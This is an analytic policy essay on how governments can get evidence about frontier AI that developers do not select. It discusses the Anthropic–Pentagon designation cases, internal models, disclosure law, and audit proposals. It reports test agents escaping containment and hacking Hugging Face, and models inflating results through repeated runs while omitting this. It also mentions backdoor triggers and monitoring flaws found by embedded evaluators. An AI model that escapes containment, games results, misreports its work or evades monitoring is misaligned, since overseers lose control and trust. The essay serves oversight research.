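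The memorandum describes a risk that grew during the negotiations, as Anthropic insisted on its terms and spoke to the press. The Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk from the company before 2 March, so its judgement changed within days. Nobody had found anything new in Claude in that time, so the Pentagon's disagreement with Anthropic did not make its judgement independent.

The Pentagon could reasonably reply that it was assessing a supplier as well as a model, and that Anthropic's behaviour in negotiations was evidence of what it might do later. That evidence is relevant to whether to keep buying from Anthropic, but it doesn't help anyone judge how Claude would perform. An official trying to win a contract dispute is also poorly placed to judge how much the evidence is worth.

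### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. On 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. It also set aside the designation under one of the two laws, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The court thought this law covered covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. It accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

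By then the government had changed its argument. It had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. It later conceded that remote access was not its real concern and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly, and challenges to its use go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April, that court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It compared harm to "a single private company" with judges managing military technology during an active conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court ruled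 for the Pentagon by two votes to one, with Judge Katsas writing the majority opinion and Judge Henderson dissenting (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

The majority read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. They thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Henderson thought the law required deception or subversion, and warned that any replacement vendor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

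On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

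### A supplier that trains the next version

The appeals court's reasoning about updates matters for every government that buys frontier AI. Anthropic argued that it had no back door into Claude and could not switch it off. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

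A customer that keeps an old model can study it for years, but the model will fall behind those that other people are using. If the customer accepts a new version, it has to redo much of its testing on a product whose training it did not see. The freedom to test Claude in private therefore gave the Pentagon independent knowledge of one version at a time.

The Pentagon already tested each new version before using it, so in upholding the exclusion the majority accepted that the department did not have to rely on those tests. One technical reason for caution is that a developer could train a model to behave normally except when it meets a particular phrase or situation. Testers who did not know the trigger would probably never find it. Volkswagen's software worked in a similar way. But the court did not find that Anthropic had done this, and any other developer could do it too. *Government doubles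 down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (Axios, 2026) reports that two of the judges raised the concern that Claude is opaque, which is true of all frontier models.

Replacing Anthropic with a more agreeable vendor would therefore end the contract dispute but leave most of the technical risk. A company that accepts "all lawful uses" also trains the next version of its model, and the Pentagon would know just as little about that training unless it demanded more information. The court records describe bargaining over what the military could do with Claude, not over access to training records or earlier versions.

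### What a threatened vendor might stop saying

The designation threatened Anthropic with far more than the loss of its Pentagon contract. That contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, but the company told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It also said that more than 100 business customers had contacted it, worried about being associated with it. These figures come from a company trying to win a lawsuit, but other vendors will have noticed that a government can threaten much more of their business than what it buys itself.

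Such a threat probably makes vendors less candid, though nobody has measured this. If Heron's developer found that the model was unreliable at choosing military targets, it might once have written this into its usage policy. After the Anthropic case, it might mention the problem quietly, describe it in vaguer terms or leave the military to find out. It might also ask fewer questions about how customers use the model. One of Michael's complaints was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, even though Amodei had confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection.

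Some lawyers and companies share this worry. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling increases contractors' uncertainty, though CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about AI's risks.

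Anthropic's behaviour is evidence against a large effect. It disclosed the eleven-month gap in its biological filters in August 2026, while it was fighting the designation in both courts. The appeals court also distinguished between refusing a contract term and speaking publicly, so a vendor that accepts the Pentagon's terms could in principle report its model's faults without fear. But Anthropic had built much of its reputation by publishing bad news about its models, and a company without that reputation would have less to lose by keeping quiet.

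## Private models that change faster than reviews

The Pentagon could test every version of Claude that Anthropic delivered to it, but developers also have many versions that they never deliver to anyone. Suppose Heron's developer releases the model in August and keeps training it. By October, the company's engineers are using a successor that can start experiments, change code on the company's servers and give instructions to other models. Customers and officials still have the August version.

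Companies sell distinct versions of a model because customers want it to behave much the same from week to week. They have less need for distinct versions internally. Kwon and Casper describe how one model can split into several variants, each trained further on the company's own data and connected to different tools, without anything that looks like a release. Companies also use "helpful-only" versions internally, which they design to comply with any request. Heron's August system card could be accurate and still contain almost no information about a variant with permission to launch a training run.

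Officials who test models may not see a developer's strongest one, because developers mostly submit models they plan to release. Classified reviews have the same limit, since they are scheduled around a release.

Officials can also question the company's staff, but an engineer who explains why the new Heron is better may be relying on an AI agent's summary of forty experiments. To check that summary, an official would need similar tools, but the best are not on sale and the rest are expensive. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day in October, at the prices customers pay. At that rate, 250 working days would cost $600,000. Even if it spent nothing on salaries, the American testing centre could buy the same help for about 17 people with its $10 million annual budget.

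### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed figures come from the developers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents' abilities are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

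This information comes through OpenAI, which chose the tasks, estimated how long they would take a person and judged the results. Even an honest count could mislead, because the company's researchers changed what they delegated during those months. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 26% of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and 72% of the tasks become easy, the rate rises to 46%, although the agents have not improved.

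The agents probably did improve a good deal. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) bases its title claim on METR's own tests of public models, and adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. But OpenAI's figures alone cannot show how much of the increase came from better models.

Epoch AI ran a harder test without relying on a developer's account. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training method, with 3,000 hours of processor time each. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't help. *AI agents can't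 yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies, and warned that most benchmarks cover narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

The two models in Epoch's test also reported inflated results. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score, and their reasoning identified this as misleading. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats. If agents like these write a company's internal research records, staff may sincerely repeat the agents' errors to officials who interview them.

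Epoch's test was also partly out of date when it was published, because newer models had come out after Epoch designed the task. Those models had probably memorised the paper they were supposed to match. They did better but still did not fully solve the task. Epoch can repeat the test with another new paper, but it will still be testing only the models that companies have chosen to sell.

OpenAI's figures and Epoch's result are compatible, because agents that cannot invent a good method may still save researchers a lot of time by running experiments and fixing code. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of this. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending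 on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 employees and examining a lot of internal data, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version of the company's August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, said it was more likely too high than too low, and added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but an official who saw only that could easily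 have imagined a speed-up of 1.3.

### What a delay costs

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough measure of how far models move while a review is under way. It combines scores on more than 40 benchmarks, as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explains. Epoch found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The frontier therefore moves, on average, by

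14 × (number of days ÷ 365) points

during a delay. A 30-day review spans about 1 point, and the year between two annual audits spans 14. Officials also go on using a review after it is finished, and reviews take time to write. If a quarterly summary takes one month to prepare and an annual audit takes two, the figures are:

| Check | Points behind on completion | Points behind just before the next one |
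|---|---|---|
| One 30-day review | 1.2 | – |
| Quarterly summary | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Annual audit | 2.3 | 16.3 |

If progress doubled, so would every figure in the table.

Real reviews can take longer than 30 days. Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July, and METR's review of the section on automated research came out on 5 November, 113 days after that date. The trend amounts to 4.3 points over that time. Anthropic also introduced Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in the interim. METR's judgement that the July models posed little catastrophic risk may well have been right, but by November people needed a judgement about the newer models.

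Progress also comes in jumps. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the index. The previous public record was 169, and at the trend rate a five-point rise would take about four months. If a government had finished a 30-day review of the best public model on 8 November, the model it reviewed would have been about four months of typical progress behind the best one the next day.

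The index doesn't show how much more dangerous a model has become, because it is an average and can rise slowly while one ability changes completely. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into UK AISI's hardest test network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The index also doesn't measure what a company allows a model to do, so Heron's score would stay the same if its developer gave it control of the training servers.

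The 14-point trend describes public models. If a company uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, officials who know only its public models are about 3.5 points behind before any review starts.

### A circle in the law

A government with legal powers might be expected to keep up by asking. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper explained why this is difficult for models that stay inside a company:

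1. A regulator can demand information only about activities that the law covers.
2. To establish that the law covers an internal model, the regulator needs to know such things as how much computation went into it, what it can do and how the company uses it.
3. The company has this information, and the regulator cannot demand it until it has established that the law applies.

A regulator examining a product on sale can start from users' complaints, press reports and rivals' tests, none of which exist for a model used only inside the company that developed it.

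Their clearest example is a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let officials request a developer's code, training data and model weights, which is more than either state law offers. But officials would have to know whom to ask, and the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the model left the developer's custody. A company could use a powerful system internally for years, in breach of its duty to cooperate, and officials might find out only from a whistleblower or when the company released it.

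Regulators don't need an investigation to learn that OpenAI trains frontier models, and New York's register will identify less obvious developers. It is harder to find out which models those companies have. State law requires regular summaries of internal risks, but the developer decides when a changed model needs a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains every day through February, adding new tools as it goes. By March the system may be much more capable, even though no single day's change was large enough to report.

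The EU's AI Act may cover some models that companies keep private. It applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and one of its recitals treats a general-purpose model as being on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models in working use. If they are right, the AI Office has more power over private models than the Act's exclusion of research models implies. However, the key boundaries are untested, and the Act probably wouldn't cover a model used only by engineers in San Francisco. Even if a model were covered, the Commission would still have to discover that it existed.

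Regulators in other industries are guaranteed information about what companies are doing. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear regulators have on-site inspectors with real-time access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must file trial protocols before testing begins.

### How governments learned of the 2026 incidents

In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside companies' systems. As far as the public record shows, no government discovered any of these incidents itself.

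In OpenAI's case, the victim, Hugging Face, raised the alarm. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible. It announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its own part on 21 July. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reported on 23 July that the White House was monitoring the matter. The same day, the FBI declined to comment for *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). OpenAI may have briefed officials privately before its announcement, but that would only have given them the company's own account a few days sooner.

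That account would not have been much use in June. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. If an official had asked its managers in June whether their tests were secure, they might have sincerely but mistakenly said yes. The monitoring alerts would have been better evidence, because they showed a problem that the people responsible had not taken seriously enough.

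The safeguards on OpenAI's public products did not show which safeguards applied in its internal tests either. The company had switched off certain safeguards for the tests. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails in its public products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

Anthropic found its own incidents by searching its records, but its first search missed one from January, which came to light only in August. For about seven months, no official could have learned of it by asking the company, because the company did not know about it.

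Britain did have direct knowledge when agents in a UK AISI test acted against real people in August, because the institute ran the test and had the records. Outsiders can also learn more when a developer gives them inside access. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI presumably wanted them to look, but a government cannot count on a developer wanting that.

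Training pauses are easier to miss than break-ins because they have no victim to report them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, stopped for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI discussed these risks publicly on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

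A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later recorded that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. On 23 October, *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the stronger defences in place when training resumed, and *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the new rule against internet access.

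It is unclear whether any government knew of the September pause while it was happening. An eleven-day pause can start and finish between two quarterly summaries. California had decided that the Hugging Face break-in was too minor to report, so a model with brief internet access and no known victim would probably be too minor as well. Officials could infer little from the company's silence because, as Dye pointed out, they did not know that it had anything to tell them. Yet the pause was important evidence, because a company in a fierce commercial race doesn't stop work on its best models for eleven days over something it considers trivial.

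### Fears about models nobody else has seen

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies, without the companies' approval. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

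Two dozen people are a small part of two large companies' staff, and frightened employees are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. "Many" could mean a tenth of the researchers or most of them. But neither company dismissed the concern in its response. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

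One advantage of the article over a risk report, for a government, is that the companies did not choose its contents. Anonymous staff could contradict official accounts that were too reassuring. The article gives officials a good reason to ask questions, but they cannot learn from it how capable the models are or what went wrong in the tests, and they have no copy of the models to examine.

Under present rules, most of the strongest duties to disclose begin with a release, which is also a problem if developers keep such models internal permanently. If Heron's successor were too dangerous to release, it would never trigger a transparency report, a detailed European Model Report or an NSA review, but its developer could still use it every day to build the next model. Californian and New York officials would receive summaries of the risk, but the government would have less evidence about the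 withheld model than about a weaker one on sale.

### Whether slowing down would close the gap

Someone might object that the speed at which models change is a problem for every overseer, however independent. UK AISI spent five months designing its hardest network itself, and two models solved it at the first attempt. Developers also struggle to keep up with their own models, as OpenAI's missed warnings show. On this view, governments that stopped relying on developers would still have outdated evidence, even if they gathered it themselves.

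The objection is right about the time it takes to build and run a test, but a government also has to find out that a model exists and get access to it. Suppose that Heron's developer and a government laboratory each need 30 days to test a new version. The developer starts immediately. The government reads about the version in a quarterly summary, on average 45 days later, and waits another 30 days for access, so it finishes on day 105. At 14 points a year, the frontier has moved 1.2 points when the developer finishes and 4 points when the government does. If progress doubles, these figures become 2.3 and 8.1. The government takes 3.5 times as long in both cases, but the gap caused by waiting for notice and access grows from nearly 3 points to nearly 6.

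Many people in the industry would rather develop AI more slowly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

Slower releases alone could widen the gap between private and public models. If Heron's developer delayed a release by 60 days and kept training at the same rate, its best private model would move a further 2.3 points ahead of the one the public could examine. Officials would have longer to test the model about to go on sale, but the delay would not help them understand the newer private one.

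Slowing development itself would do more. If the frontier moved at half the speed, every review would stay current for twice as long, and governments would have time to build harder tests and train people to run them. Officials would also have to check whether each company had really slowed down. Outsiders could easily overlook OpenAI's pauses while they were under way, and a fake pause might look much the same to them as a real one.

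Even if a company stopped changing its models entirely, officials would still depend on what it knew and chose to tell them. If Anthropic had stopped changing its models in January, officials could have spent the next seven months reading its documents without learning of the January break-in.

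## What separation from developers would require in practice

Epistemic separation means giving a government evidence, tests and expertise that the developer does not select, supply or approve. Officials could have learned of the January break-in before Anthropic did only if they had the company's test transcripts or a report from the organisation whose systems the model had entered. Separation can never be complete, because the developer has the model and most of the records about it. For each important question about a model, a government can realistically aim to have at least one piece of evidence that would have been different if the developer's account were wrong.

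Seven requirements follow from this aim. The table pairs each with a failure it would prevent, using the invented model Heron.

| Requirement | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The government chooses the question and the measure | The developer reports a true score on a test that misses the danger |
| The developer has not seen the test | Heron scores well, or deliberately badly, because it has practised on the questions |
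| The developer cannot withdraw access | An institute softens a finding so that it will get the next model |
| The government has its own staff and computing power | The company can watch a test, limit it or stop it |
| The company does not choose or pay its assessor | Assessors compete for work by being lenient |
| The assessor can publish | Other agencies and the public never hear of a bad result |
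| Some evidence comes from outside the company | Officials cannot discover an incident that the company has missed |

No current proposal fully meets all seven.

### Choosing the measure

A recent disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

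Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester shows the model a passage and records the probability *p* that it gave to each word that actually came next. For a passage of *N* words,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), where *n* = *N*

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely words. Better predictors have lower perplexity. Calculating perplexity takes little computation, and it usually falls smoothly as developers train larger models on more text.

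On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

Suppose two versions of Heron both have a perplexity of 4 on the same passages, but one has spent months practising on simulated networks and breaks into 80% of them, while the other breaks into 10%. A limit on perplexity would not distinguish between them, and a developer at the limit could keep making its model more dangerous through such practice. The developer could also choose which version to measure. Training a model to be a helpful assistant often makes it worse at predicting ordinary text, so the finished product might comply with a limit that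 the earlier version would have broken.

A government could prevent some of this by choosing the passages and specifying the version. It would also need other tests, because perplexity can't detect hacking skill. Kaplan's objections are good, but both companies have an interest in which measure is chosen, since any agreed limit would bind them. Even in good faith, either company could prefer a measure that suits its own models.

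The wording of a legal threshold also matters. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A tester who proved that Heron could help a novice make a pathogen might still be unable to show that anyone was about to make one.

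Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics instead of checking the ones a company has picked. Kalkar and colleagues would go further by having legislators decide which risks matter, standards bodies set the methods and assessors apply them. This division seems right for a government because it separates political questions, such as how many deaths count as a catastrophe, from technical ones, such as how many attempts a model should get at a test.

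### Keeping the questions secret

The NSA's benchmark is classified, but a civilian agency can also withhold its test data. In July 2026, NIST launched a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation (NIST, 2026). Outside experts supply a task and unpublished data, developers submit models, and NIST scores every model the same way and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. NIST hopes to eventually run hundreds of tests, some of them on sensitive but unclassified data.

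NIST's evaluation platform began with three tests and results from a single model. The tests involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), so they reveal little about whether a model can hack or deceive. Developers also take part voluntarily. An agency could still apply the method to more dangerous abilities. It works best when the model runs on the government's computers, where the developer cannot record the questions.

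As with the NSA's benchmark, secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should share as much as possible by default, so that others can judge and repeat their work. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian position allows evaluators to withhold sensitive material, such as biological and hacking questions, that could help criminals or leak into training data. An agency could balance openness and secrecy by writing 300 questions, using 100 each year and publishing most of them afterwards. Outsiders would then find its mistakes, though a year late.

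### Access that survives a bad result

Kalkar and colleagues propose to replace a developer's goodwill with a procedure for what they call independent verification organisations, which are licensed bodies that assess AI systems:

1. The assessor writes a plan before testing starts, naming the model version, the question and the evidence it needs.
2. A separate oversight body decides whether the requests are proportionate.
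3. A company that objects must offer an alternative.
4. If the two sides still disagree, an arbitrator makes a binding decision.

Even then, a company might lack the evidence or refuse to hand it over. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore let an assessor report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion. If Heron's developer withheld its monitoring logs, the assessor would record that it could not judge the monitoring, instead of passing it. Governments could adopt this practice now, without any new law.

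Even with legal access, auditors could not answer every question. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four assurance levels. At the lowest, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the next, a near-term goal for the leading companies, they would see more confidential information and assess the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The two highest levels are not yet technically feasible, so no auditor can currently guarantee that a company hasn't hidden a model.

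Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits. Under its law, SB 315, large frontier developers must hire a third party every year from 2028 to audit their compliance with the law. The law's requirements include publishing a safety framework that covers how the company uses outside assessors. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but the developer hires them, and no public body decides who is qualified. An auditor could find that Heron's developer had fully followed its safety framework even if the framework was too weak. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading companies release a model about every two months, so a yearly audit could cover six.

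Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a more ambitious federal plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would make risk assessments compulsory, require outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Sacks has a point that a leading company can benefit from rules it helped to write and can easily afford. But compulsory outside testing would weaken Anthropic's control over what officials learn about its models. Legislators could accept that part of the plan while taking the measures and thresholds from someone other than Anthropic.

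### Who pays and who can publish

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities the banks were selling. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to give high ratings. Kalkar and colleagues expect the same problem wherever AI companies choose and pay their own assessors.

AI companies would still pay for the assessments, but through a compulsory fund. A separate administrator would choose an assessor for each job, check it for conflicts of interest and pay it for each completed stage of the work, whatever it found. A protected reserve would cover repeat tests and disputes, and neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto that spending. American companies already pay for the oversight of their financial auditors, and drug companies pay fees that support the regulator's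 review of their trials.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to companies. It wants the government to oversee private auditors because, in its view, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politicians. But the industry's fees would be opt-in, so a company that disliked its auditor's findings might stop paying, and one with something to hide might never join.

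The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, for reviews under Executive Order 14409. These centres have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers they would assess. They do rely on government money, so they are less protected from a president who dislikes their findings than from a company.

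An assessor with independent funding also needs the right to publish. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. In 2026 the Forum endorsed assessments inside companies, on conditions that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adopts. Evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose their conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the company or payments that depend on the result. These conditions protect evaluators once they have access, but the company still decides whether to grant it.

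When METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack, their terms let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. Amodei has proposed letting companies remove material that is sensitive for security, legal or commercial reasons, or that belongs to third parties, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. This would be an improvement, though much of the evidence about how fast a company's research is going could count as commercially sensitive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators at least state whether a redaction affects their conclusions.

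### Staff, computers and a budget

The American testing centre's $10 million would pay for only about 17 people to use AI as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher. If each person also cost $400,000 in pay and overheads, the money would cover ten people and no computers. A more realistic budget for a team of 40 might look like this:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| AI use, at $600,000 a person | $24 million |
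| Pay and overheads, at $400,000 a person | $16 million |
| Chips, secure rooms and maintenance | $10 million |
| Outside specialists to build new tests | $5 million |
| Total | $55 million |

Only the first line is based on a published figure. That estimate may be too high, because testers may need less help than OpenAI's researchers and prices may fall. The total is still less than UK AISI's budget. It is a large increase for the American centre but modest for a government that wants to understand a technology it considers vital to national security.

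The first line also has a problem that more money won't solve. A government that buys this much AI pays the companies it assesses and relies on their models to read transcripts, write tests and judge results. If Heron helped to assess its successor, the two might share a blind spot. METR and Redwood Research had to delegate much of their analysis of the Hugging Face attack to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An agency could reduce this dependence by using a rival company's model, or one it had downloaded, and by having people check a random sample of the work.

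### Evidence from elsewhere

Officials can get some evidence without asking the developer. When a model breaks into someone's computers, the victim has its own records. Hugging Face's logs, for example, showed what OpenAI's agents had done on its servers. A government with a duty team to collect such logs within days could check the developer's explanation against them, but it would still need the developer's records to learn why the model acted as it did.

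Whistleblowers can reveal models, test results and arguments that would otherwise stay inside a company. Evaluators working inside a company need the same legal protection as its employees, because they might see something serious that their contract forbids them to publish. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for good-faith safety research, provided auditors follow accepted practice.

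A government has full control over tests of models whose weights it can download. These models are less capable than the best private ones, so testing them can't show what the private ones can do. But an agency can use them to train staff and check its methods. For instance, it could train a downloaded model to hide an ability, then see whether a team that hasn't been told can find the ability.

Computing records could show that a large training run may have taken place. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that capacity. A model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would then need

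10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

With 30,000 chips, this would take about 96 days. Records from chip sellers, electricity suppliers and the owners of rented data centres could therefore alert officials to a run that nobody had told them about. The records would not show whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one for customers. They are also less independent when the developer owns the data centre, as Google does.

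### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What it would add | What the developer could still decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Editorial control and limits on conflicts of interest | Whether to invite an evaluator |
| Frontier AI auditing (Brundage and colleagues) | Audits of the whole company, with stated levels of confidence | Whether to take part, unless a law or customer requires it |
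| *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* | Continuous access like an employee's, and quarterly reports | Whether to host evaluators, and on what terms |
| Verification organisations (Kalkar and colleagues) | Compulsory funding, assigned assessors and binding arbitration | Very little, but most of the necessary institutions do not exist |
| Clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | Accreditation and neutral assignment | Whether to join the fee scheme |
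| Federally funded centres (Federation of American Scientists) | Secure testing without developers' money | Whether to submit a model |
| NIST's platform | Undisclosed data and common scoring | Whether to submit a model, and which version |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A compulsory yearly audit from 2028 | The choice of auditor and much of the framework |
| Amodei's plan | Compulsory testing and power to block training | Nothing about whether to take part, though a developer wrote the first draft |

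The proposals mostly complement each other. Kalkar and colleagues' fund could pay for the audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, and the auditors could use questions that NIST had kept secret. The main weakness of most of the proposals is that developers can decline to take part.

The two proposals also differ in how much a government would learn. Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, the oversight body would receive every full report, while a regulator would see one when the company had to correct something. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* would send serious concerns to the company's senior safety officer, then to its board, and to a government body only if both failed to act. This order gives the company a fair chance to fix a problem, but a private evaluator could then understand Heron very well while officials read a redacted report. If governments want embedding to improve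 their own knowledge, they need a right to the full findings.

### Inspectors and bank examiners

Embedding is the only current proposal that would let outsiders watch private models as they change. In its first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitored its internal agents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the employee found that changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so monitoring was much less likely to cover it. METR thought the flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed another flaw within 24 hours of METR finding it.

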